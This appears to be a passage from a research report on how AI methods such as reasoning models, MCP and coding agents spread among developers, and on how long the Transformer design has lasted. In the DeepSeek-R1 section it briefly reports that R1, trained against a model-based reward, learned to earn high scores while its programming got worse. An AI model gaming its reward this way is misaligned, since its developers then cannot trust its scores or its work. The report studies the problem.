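That last date is a matter of judgement, but a remark by Simon Willison suggests a way to set it. When Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, Willison noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that Mistral and Meta's Llama were now the only big model families without one. Once only a few developers lack something, its absence counts against a new model. The table below therefore uses the date when the sixth of eight developers adopted the pattern, leaving two without it.

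The eight companies are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) places the first six in the top tier of Arena's ranking in March 2026. Including Meta and Mistral makes the sample less biased towards companies that did well later. "Most" means five of the eight, counting the originator if it is one of them. A preview counts as adoption if the public could use it.

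| Pattern and starting point | First copy | Fifth of eight | Sixth of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants, from InstructGPT (Jan 2022) | 14 months (Anthropic) | 20 months (Alibaba) | 21 months (xAI) |
| Chat assistants, from ChatGPT (Nov 2022) | 3 months (Anthropic) | 9 months (Alibaba) | 11 months (xAI) |
| Reasoning before answering, from o1-preview (Sep 2024) | 2 months (DeepSeek) | 5 months (xAI) | 5 months (Anthropic) |
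| Model Context Protocol, from Anthropic's launch (Nov 2024) | 4 months (OpenAI) | 6 months (Mistral) | At most 12 months (xAI) |
| Research agents, from Google's Deep Research (Dec 2024) | 2 months (OpenAI) | 5 months (Alibaba) | 7 months (Mistral) |
| Coding agents, from Devin (Mar 2024) | 11 months (Anthropic) | 21 months (Mistral) | More than 21 months |
| Coding agents, from Claude Code (Feb 2025) | 2 months (OpenAI) | 9 months (Mistral) | More than 9 months |

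Chat assistants and coding agents have two rows each, one counted from the first product and one from the later product that made them popular. The median time to the fifth developer is six months either way, because the choice of starting point affects only the two slowest cases.

The choice of which developers to count matters more. If only Stanford HAI's six counted, "most" would mean four, and reasoning would have reached that point in three months instead of five.

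Counting all eight companies is misleading for chat assistants, because xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek started in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The fifth company to adopt was the last of the five that already existed. Three of those five had a chat assistant by 21 March 2023, when Google opened Bard to the public, so chat assistants spread to a majority of them in less than four months.

### How reasoning spread

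The best-documented case is reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced it on 12 September, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers.

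OpenAI also named the general method, which was to use *reinforcement learning* to improve the model's *chain of thought*, the steps it writes before its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Two graphs showed accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think. Rivals therefore learned that the method worked and that spending more on it would probably improve results further.

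OpenAI's announcement of o1 left out the training algorithm, the rewards and the data. OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but ChatGPT users saw only a summary written by the model. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden reasoning for signs of manipulation. Hiding the reasoning also made o1 harder to distil.

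Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the models as an extension of the "think step by step" trick, which a paper introduced in May 2022. Anyone could copy that trick in seconds by adding a sentence to a prompt, but training a model to reason well took much more work. If the 2022 paper counts as the first public showing, the method took 33 months to spread instead of five.

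DeepSeek (2024) released the first rival, R1-Lite-Preview, 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek claimed similar results on AIME and MATH, and let users see the model's reasoning. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found the two models equally good at high-school competition mathematics, but thought DeepSeek's was worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. Matching o1-preview in mathematics, where it was strongest, shows that this kind of model had spread, but not that the two models were equally good overall.

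Alibaba previewed its reasoning model QwQ eight days later. Google followed on 19 December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which used techniques that o1 had pioneered, according to *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model* (Albergotti, 2024). xAI became the fifth developer with a reasoning model on 19 February 2025, when it announced two in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), and Anthropic became the sixth five days later. DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Anthropic all let users see the reasoning, which OpenAI had kept hidden.

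### What DeepSeek published

On 20 January 2025, between the Google and xAI releases, DeepSeek (2025) released the full R1 with its weights and a technical report explaining how to do what OpenAI had only shown to be possible. The licence allowed anyone to sell products built on R1 or train other models on its outputs.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Without showing it examples of good reasoning, they gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics with a single correct result and programming tasks with test cases. They used a template to have the model put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. They gave it one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format.

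The training algorithm was GRPO. The critic model that it does without is typically about as large as the model in training, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory and computing power. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and gave each an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it was than the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, so the format reward makes no difference, and 4 of them are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones, with a limit on how far each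 update can move it. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the questions can't be too easy or too hard.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during training. Its answers grew longer without anyone asking for that, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read.

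To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on those. Finally, it ran another round of reinforcement learning that covered both reasoning and general helpfulness.

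The paper also warned rivals about using a model instead of fixed rules to judge helpfulness. When DeepSeek did this, R1 learned to earn high scores while getting worse at programming problems. The researchers therefore used model-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training round's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the much higher cost of training the base model. DeepSeek added the cost and many of the training settings in a later version of the paper, so rivals did not have them in January. It also left out some things a complete copy would need, including the base model's training data, according to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*.

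### Did publication speed up the spread?

Four of the eight developers had a reasoning model before DeepSeek published its method. xAI released one 30 days after the paper, and Anthropic did so after 35 days. Both had probably begun work well before the paper came out, since a month leaves little time to train, test and release a large model. The paper may have helped them with details or led them to release sooner, but it can't explain why most leading developers adopted reasoning.

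Publication probably helped later adopters more. Mistral trained its first reasoning models, Magistral, with a modified version of GRPO and released them on 10 June 2025, almost nine months after o1-preview. Smaller companies and university groups could also start from R1's weights, which saved them the cost of both the research and a base model.

DeepSeek's prices also put pressure on other developers. *Google adds Thinking Mode to Flash 2.0* lists o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about 27 times less. Developers that had planned to charge a premium for reasoning now had a rival offering it for less than many ordinary models cost.

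By spring 2025, a model without reasoning was at a clear disadvantage. On 25 March, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on by default. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning, trailed the older o1 on Epoch AI's index. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released that April without reasoning, scored 132.69 in Epoch's data to December 2025, below the 135.24 of the seven-month-old o1-preview, although the ranges for the two scores overlap.

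Models without extended reasoning could still improve. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max that answers directly came out that September and scored 145.27, three points above o1. A model can look incomplete if it lacks a method its contemporaries use, even when it is better than the previous year's best model.

### Why did other patterns spread faster or slower?

Chat assistants are the best evidence that publishing a method isn't enough to make it standard. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 and soon described how it worked. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce the kind people preferred. Guo and colleagues call this two-stage method widely adopted. Anthropic was the first rival among the eight to release an assistant trained this way. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023, according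 to ScriptByAI, more than 13 months after InstructGPT but only 104 days after ChatGPT.

The method had changed little in between, but ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days, and every competitor could see the demand. Anthropic had already trained an early Claude in 2022 and held it back, so the delay was partly a decision about when to release. Forecasters who measure the delay from a research paper therefore need to ask whether rivals are unable to copy the idea or see no reason to sell it yet.

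Research agents, which plan a series of web searches, read the results and write a report with citations, spread quickly because developers already had most of the parts. For a company that had a reasoning model and a search engine it could use, building an agent was a much smaller project than training a new model. Google launched Deep Research for paying Gemini users on 11 December 2024, alongside Gemini 2.0 (Gunning, 2024, *Introducing Gemini 2.0*). OpenAI released a product with the same name 53 days later. xAI announced its version, DeepSearch, together with its first reasoning models, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* described it as similar to Google's and OpenAI's.

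A company may offer a pattern in one product before it offers it in others. Google didn't let outside developers build with its research agent until 11 December 2025, exactly a year after subscribers got it. A software company that wanted to put the agent in its own product therefore had to wait a year longer than the table shows.

*Tool calling* lets a model use other software, such as a calendar or a database. A developer gives the model a list describing the available tools. When the model needs one, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the developer's program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. OpenAI offered this to developers in June 2023, and several rivals followed over the next year. It was not yet universal in early 2025, when the first version of R1 couldn't use tools. Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version, and the May 2025 update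 added it.

AI companies also kept extending tool calling after they had adopted it, so a single adoption date would leave out years of gradual improvement. Google introduced built-in tools with Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, but developers could not combine them with their own tools in a single request until March 2026. Anthropic's *Release Notes* show that Claude gained a tool for retrieving whole web pages and PDF documents only in September 2025.

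The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to tools and data, has a clearer start date, because Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024. Connecting each of 10 applications to each of 50 tools could require 500 separate connectors (10 × 50) without a standard, but only 60 implementations (10 + 50) if every application and tool supports the protocol once.

A shared standard also becomes more attractive as more people use it. When OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, its customers gained access to connectors that others had already built, and tool developers had a stronger reason to support the protocol. Google and Alibaba announced support in April, and Mistral added it in May. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation, co-founded by OpenAI, under the Linux Foundation. Rivals then had one less reason to avoid it, because a competitor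 no longer controlled it.

MCP took at least as long as reasoning to reach its fifth developer, even though a company can add support for a protocol without training a new model. In theory, it could have spread in weeks. Rivals may have waited to see whether it would catch on, since supporting a standard that nobody else uses has little value.

Coding agents are harder to date than the other cases. They read a project's files, edit them and run the program to check the result. The start-up Cognition showed one, Devin, in March 2024, 11 months before Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a limited research preview in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Willison explained that Claude Code could run tests and keep revising its code, but warned that a long session might cost several dollars. OpenAI released its Codex command-line agent 51 days after the Claude Code preview. Google and Alibaba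 had public coding agents by July 2025, but Mistral didn't release its command-line agent until that December.

Coding assistants gradually gained the ability to edit files and run commands, so it is unclear exactly when one became an agent. If Mistral's earlier coding assistant counted as an agent, Alibaba would be the fifth developer, and the spread time from Claude Code would be five months instead of nine.

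Five cases are too few to separate the effects of publication, cost, demand and standards. Reasoning models spread fast even though their inventor withheld the method, while InstructGPT had no rival product for a year even though its method was published. Visible demand fits the cases best, because the first copy came within four months whenever a product had already attracted attention. But this is partly circular, since the patterns people remember are the ones that attracted attention.

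### The S-curve and the Bass model

Adoption often follows an *S-curve*. If you plot the share of adopters over time, the line rises slowly at first, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens when few people are left to adopt. The marketing researcher Frank Bass published a simple model of this in 1969:

new adopters in a period = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product at the start of the period, so 1 − F is the share who don't. The number p is the chance that one of them adopts independently, for example after seeing an advertisement. The term qF is the extra chance from imitation, which grows as more people adopt.

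If p is 0.05 a month, q is 0.5, and nobody has adopted at the start, then (0.05 + 0)(1 − 0) = 5% adopt in the first month. In the second, another (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05)(1 − 0.05) = 7.1% adopt. The same formula gives the later months.

| Month | New adopters | Total adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 63.9% |
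| 7 | 13.3% | 77.2% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 87.2% |

Adoption grows fastest in the sixth month, when many people have adopted but many others still can adopt. Without imitation, only 34% would have adopted by month eight.

The model works best with thousands of adopters, and eight developers are far too few to separate independent adoption (p) from imitation (q). For example, OpenAI was the first to adopt reasoning, in September 2024, and six of the eight developers had it after six months. The model produces that result with independent adoption alone (p = 0.19, q = 0) or with imitation alone (p = 0, q = 0.54).

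| Months after o1-preview | Actual number | Independent adoption only | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Imitation fits better at three months, and independent adoption fits better at nine. The difference is never much more than one developer, so one company releasing a few weeks earlier or later could reverse the result. F is a share of the developers that eventually adopt, so a forecaster also has to guess whether all eight developers ever will.

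Training time could also explain the slow start. No rival released a reasoning model in the first two months. If each of the other seven had a 19% chance of releasing one every month, the probability of this would be only about 5%, which seems to favour imitation. But a company needs time to train a model even if it decides to copy the first one immediately. The Bass model has no term for that delay, so fitting it can attribute the delay to imitation. For a handful of developers, a list of past spread times is a better guide than a fitted curve.

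### Adoption by firms and the public

Adoption by the companies that make models is weak evidence of how many people use them. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that 88% of organisations used AI and that four in five university students used generative AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that generative AI had reached 53% of the population, faster than personal computers or the internet did.

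Generative AI reached half the population less than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, although many of those people may use it only occasionally. That is fast by the standards of the Bass model. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reviewed earlier studies in 1990 and found average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time measured in years. At those values, a product takes about six and a half years to reach half of its eventual users.

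Agent use, which these figures don't measure, is much less common. In McKinsey's survey *The State of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with one. No more than 10% reported expanding agent use in any single business function, such as IT or marketing. McKinsey collected the answers in summer 2025, so the 2026 figures are probably higher. By the time of the survey, at least five of the eight developers were selling or giving away research agents.

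Unreliability is one reason for the delay. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can complete ordinary computer tasks, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3% in a year, according to Stanford HAI. A developer can launch a useful product with an agent that fails a third of the time, because users can try it and check the result. But it is harder for a firm to automate a process with that agent, because if the process consists of three such tasks in a row and the failures are independent, the agent will complete all three only about 29% of the time (0.663³).

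## Do methods outlast the models that introduced them?

Methods usually outlast the models that introduced them by years. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, has been in general use for about eight years, roughly 60 times the median time a model leads Epoch AI's index. Three other well-known methods stayed on top for two to six years before something replaced them. These figures depend on what counts as the same method, and many recent models keep only part of the original Transformer.

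### What a Transformer does

A language model is a stack of *layers*, each of which processes the output of the one before. Until 2017 the best ones were *recurrent networks*, which read a text one token at a time and update a fixed-size summary of it. Details from early in a long text tend to drop out of the summary. Training is also slow, because the network can't process a token until it has finished the previous one.

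The Transformer replaced the running summary with *attention*, which gives each token direct access to others in the text. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, write it like this:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V contain these lists for the whole text. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and a closer match gets a higher score. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps longer lists from producing larger scores. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The token then receives an average of the values, weighted by those shares.

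In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the scores for "it" might be 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "because". If we ignore the other words, softmax turns these scores into 67%, 24% and 9%, so most of the information the model adds to "it" comes from "cat". The layer then processes each token separately in a *feed-forward* step, and the next layer does the same two steps again.

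Graphics chips can do all these comparisons at once, which makes training fast. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

The first Transformers translated English into German and French. Better translation models surpassed them within about a year, but the Transformer design has lasted much longer. In late 2025, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* still described Transformer-based models as the state of the art in text and code. Google's 2026 model page, *Gemma 4 31B*, calls the smaller Gemma 4 12B a single Transformer.

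### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the start-up MosaicML, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still be state of the art on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it.

Rush explained his side in an episode of the CS224U podcast (2022). He had been impressed by S4, a *state-space model*, which updates a running state much as a recurrent network does. He also wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But he added, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid risky changes. Chipmakers then build hardware to suit Transformers, which makes any alternative harder to try.

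Frankle's main reason was that good designs are hard to find. On Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle*, he pointed to convolutional networks, which had dominated computer vision for years and which his customers still preferred. The comparison is weaker now that Transformers are also used for images and video, but convolutional networks still led for most of a decade. Frankle also noted that attention takes little compute compared with the feed-forward layers of a very large model, so there is little reason to remove it. He was still confident in November 2024 on Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 47* (2024). According to TubeGraph's summary, he said that moving from the previous leading design to the Transformer had taken about a generation.

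In early December 2026, the bet has less than four weeks to run, and Frankle seems to have around a 97% chance of winning. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their full designs, but Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reported in June that GPT, Claude, Gemini and almost all other mainstream models are based on the Transformer. Rush's best chance is to argue over what "Transformer-like" means.

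### Why did two forecasting sites disagree?

In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave Frankle's side of the bet a 98% chance. Several months later, traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the same bet, gave it 64%. A related Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, had an earlier deadline and an explicitly broad definition.

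| Question | Date | Chance that Transformers still lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wager, on Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| The wager, on Metaculus | Late 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| The wager, on Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| The wager, on Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |
| The broad question, on Manifold | December 2024 | 68% | 55 |
| The broad question, on Manifold | December 2025 | 97% | 70 |

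Differences in wording can't explain much of the gap between the two sites, because both took their question from the bet. But the bet's terms are vague, and Manifold's traders might have read them more strictly. One trader reported asking Rush about *mixtures of experts*, in which only some parts of the network process each token. Rush said these count as Transformers as long as the experts do. Another trader asked about models that mix attention with other layers and got no clear answer.

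As a rough calculation, suppose there was a 53% chance that an ordinary Transformer would lead, a 45% chance that a mixed design would, and a 2% chance that something entirely new would. A price of 64% would then mean that traders gave a leading mixed design only a 24% chance of counting as "Transformer-like" (0.53 + 0.45 × 0.24 = 0.64). That seems too low for a model that still contains attention.

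Incentives don't explain the gap well either. People often leave a market a few points short of certainty because the remaining gain isn't worth tying up their money, but buying Frankle's side at 64% would return a 56% profit in under nine months if it won. Play money probably matters in another way, since few people will look for mispriced bets when they can't win real money.

Thin trading is the best explanation. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the wager market gained three traders and its volume rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. The broad question stood at 68% on Manifold when its volume was only 3,798, and at 97% a year later, when its volume was about 18,000. Its deadline was also much closer by then, which would have raised the price anyway. A third market, Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, allows recurrent layers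 alongside attention, so its definition is about as broad as possible. It has a later deadline, but with ten traders it stood at only 63%.

Only 19 people forecast on the Metaculus question, so its 98% isn't strong evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the forecast rose over the same period as the one on the broad Manifold question. In late 2024, the will_aldred and elifland question on Metaculus and the broad Manifold question were only four points apart.

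### How much can change before a Transformer stops being one?

Many new models are *hybrids*, which use full attention in some layers and a method that needs less computation in the rest. That method is often *linear attention*, which keeps a running summary of the text so that computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that developers keep some full attention because models with only linear attention may be worse at retrieving details from much earlier in the text.

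Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use linear attention and six use full attention, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). Only those six store a key and a value for every earlier token, so the memory that grows with the text is about a quarter of what it would be if all 24 used full attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 is also a hybrid. In IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, a director describes hybrids with state-space designs in more than two-thirds of their layers and calls the design "only partially transformer-based".

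Hybrids can also be better than ordinary Transformers, at least when the models are small. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared several designs at about a billion parameters.

| Design | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 0.622 | 0.492 | 0.933 |
| Full attention in a quarter of layers | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.914 |
| No full attention | 0.624 | 0.485 | 0.921 |

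The hybrid beat the Transformer on all three. Even the model without full attention won on two, so these tests give little evidence that attention is essential. But the margins are small, and a design that works at a billion parameters may not work at a trillion.

In January 2025, MiniMax used full attention in only one of every eight layers of its MiniMax-01 models, which Fichtl and colleagues describe as competitive with GPT-4o. But the company went back to full attention for MiniMax-M2 in October 2025.

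Whether hybrids count as Transformers depends on the definition. Under the broad Manifold question, anything still recognisable as a modified Transformer counts. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, the test is whether attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing of information between tokens. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* treats a "significant fusion" of a Transformer with other components as something new. The table applies each definition to four designs.

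| Design | Still recognisable? | Attention does most of the mixing? | Free of any significant fusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Yes | Yes, if its linear layers count | Probably not |
| Granite 4.0 | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Recurrent networks of 2016 | No | No | No |

An even stricter definition of a Transformer would require every layer to compare each token with all the earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, did not meet it, because it alternated full attention with layers that compared only nearby tokens. By this definition, the Transformer stayed at the frontier for less than three years. If any model with some attention counts, the Transformer has been there since 2017 and will almost certainly remain there beyond 2026.

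Which definition is useful depends on who needs it. A company that sells chips built for attention needs to know whether any attention layers will remain. A company paying for memory cares more about how many remain, and by that measure Qwen3.5 is already a different design.

It is also less certain than it seemed that full attention must take quadratic time. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cited a proof that it must, unless a well-known conjecture is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture. The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention, but the proof no longer rules one out. If someone found one, developers would have less reason to replace attention.

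### Methods that something else replaced

The Transformer has lasted unusually long. The dates below mark when each method began to lead its field and when another method replaced it. Other analysts could reasonably move some of these dates by a year.

| Method | Began to lead | Lost its place | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks for language | September 2014 | October 2018 | 4 years |
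| Generative adversarial networks for images | November 2015 | May 2021 | 5.5 years |
| Telling a model to think step by step | May 2022 | September 2024 | 2.3 years |

Researchers published the LSTM, the most successful kind of recurrent network, in 1997, but it became the dominant method for language tasks only after Google researchers used it for translation in 2014. The Transformer beat it at translation in 2017. Google's BERT, a Transformer that set records on many language tasks, ended the LSTM's general lead in October 2018. Google Translate was still using a recurrent network to write its translations in June 2020, because that ran faster than a Transformer.

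A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. Researchers introduced GANs in 2014 and had them working reliably by late 2015. *Diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into an image in small steps, beat the best GANs on a standard test in May 2021. By the end of 2022, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had made diffusion the usual way to generate images.

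The prompt trick lasted the shortest time. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to questions raised one GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it advised developers to leave the instruction out. Guo and colleagues found that another common trick, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, made DeepSeek-R1's results worse.

None of these methods disappeared completely. Some image generators still use adversarial training to sharpen their output or to work in fewer steps. Reasoning models still work step by step. The linear layers in hybrids update a fixed-size summary, as recurrent networks did, but they train much faster. Any forecast that a method will last or "die" therefore needs to define those terms carefully.

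### What does the theory of dominant designs predict?

Economists and management researchers noticed similar patterns in manufacturing. In *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978), Abernathy and Utterback argued that companies in a young industry try many different products until one *dominant design* wins, as Ford's Model T did among cars. After that, companies compete mainly by making the same kind of product better and more cheaply.

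Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, used the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers to describe technological change as a cycle. A breakthrough starts a period in which rival designs compete. One becomes dominant, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They counted a design as dominant if it had at least half of new sales or installations for four years in a row.

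The Transformer fits much of this account. Rush reviewed its first five years for a 2022 talk and found that the important advances had been in data and training, while the core design had hardly changed. Anderson and Tushman also found that a breakthrough rarely becomes dominant in its original form. The 2017 Transformer had one half for reading the source text and another for writing the translation, but most language models now use only the second.

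Hybrids are harder to classify, but they look more like an improvement to a dominant design than a replacement for it. Developers can convert an existing Transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers, so they don't have to abandon their models, software or skills. Still, hybrids could mean that a new period of competition has begun. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) already refers to a "current hybrid era", and the variety of hybrids is growing. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways to combine or share different kinds of layer.

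Some researchers want a bigger change. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google to lead OpenAI's research on model designs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes others who have left leading AI companies to build alternatives. It also acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that the present approach will soon stop working.

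The theory has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. It doesn't predict how long a dominant design will last, so a forecaster has to estimate that another way, for instance with the rule that infers remaining life from age. And by Anderson and Tushman's test, nobody can be sure a design is dominant until four years after it takes over, which is longer than the step-by-step prompt lasted.

### Do we only remember the methods that lasted?

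People rarely study how long little-used methods lasted, so this section covers only famous ones. This *survivorship bias* makes methods in general look more durable than they are.

The essayist Gwern lists dozens of attempts to fix or replace standard attention, and concluded in mid-2023 that none had superseded it outside a few niches. For example, in 2021 Liu, Dai and colleagues reported in *Pay Attention to MLPs* that a simpler network without standard self-attention could match Transformers in important language and vision tasks. Leading developers nevertheless kept using attention.

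In a hypothetical example, researchers publish 100 methods. Leading developers never adopt 90 of them, use six for three years and use four for ten years. People who remember only the four that lasted longest will conclude that methods last ten years. The median time in use is three years among the ten adopted methods and zero among all 100. A method that most leading developers already use should be compared with the ten, and one that exists only in a new paper with all 100.

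Using a list of methods written before anyone knew which would last can reduce the bias. The 2017 Transformer paper provides such a list by describing the parts of its design one by one.

| Part of the 2017 design | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Still in use, though many hybrids have it in only some layers |
| Feed-forward step | Still in use, often as a mixture of experts |
| Shortcuts that carry each layer's input past it | Still in use |
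| Separate halves for reading and writing | OpenAI's first GPT dropped the reading half in June 2018 |
| Fixed wave patterns to mark word order | The first GPT learned its markers instead, and most models now use a third method |
| Simple on-off function (ReLU) in the feed-forward step | The first GPT used a smoother function |
| Rescaling the numbers after each step | GPT-2 moved this before each step in February 2019 |

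OpenAI had changed four of the seven parts within 20 months. The list has some bias, since people still read the paper only because the design as a whole succeeded. But it shows that less of the original design has lasted than the name "Transformer" implies, which suggests that forecasts should be about particular parts. For example, somebody could check a forecast that most leading open-weight models will still use full attention in at least one layer at the end of 2028.

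## How well were earlier AI timelines estimated?

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Of 13 benchmark forecasts made between 2021 and early 2025, 11 were too low. The largest miss was in mathematics, where a model reached roughly the score in June 2022 that forecasters had expected for June 2025. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer on test scores, but they missed AI companies' revenue by almost half.

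### How long did others take to match GPT-3?

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The fullest study of how others caught up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours researching it in 2022 and examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning they predicted text one token at a time, used all their parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The other two were clearly weaker.

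Cottier considered four routes by which a developer can obtain such a model:

- *Open publication:* the original developer releases it.
- *Replication:* another developer trains a model of identical design from scratch and scores within 2% of the original.
- *Incremental research:* a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a model that is at least as good.
- *Multiple discovery:* two developers reach the same result independently.

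Until May 2022, developers built their own GPT-3-like models through incremental research. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared. But it published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so an outsider would have measured the gap as 19 months.

The first successful replication was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It barely qualified, with accuracy averaging about 2% lower than GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks, and researchers had to apply for the weights. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. The GPT-3 case can therefore support a lag of 7, 19 or 23 months, or at least 29 months by the immediate-download standard.

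The main obstacle was the cost of computing. Cottier's estimates show how far it fell in two years:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough, and the 90% interval for the cost of GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million. Better chips explain much of the fall in cost, since the ones Meta used could be up to six times as efficient.

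Expertise was the second obstacle, though money could partly replace it. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing. With $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failed attempts and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

Google and DeepMind already had the money and expertise to build large language models, but in Cottier's view they did not realise how useful these models were, or how predictably they improved with size, until GPT-3 came out. Their lag therefore depended mostly on when they decided to start, which a forecaster can't work out from chip prices.

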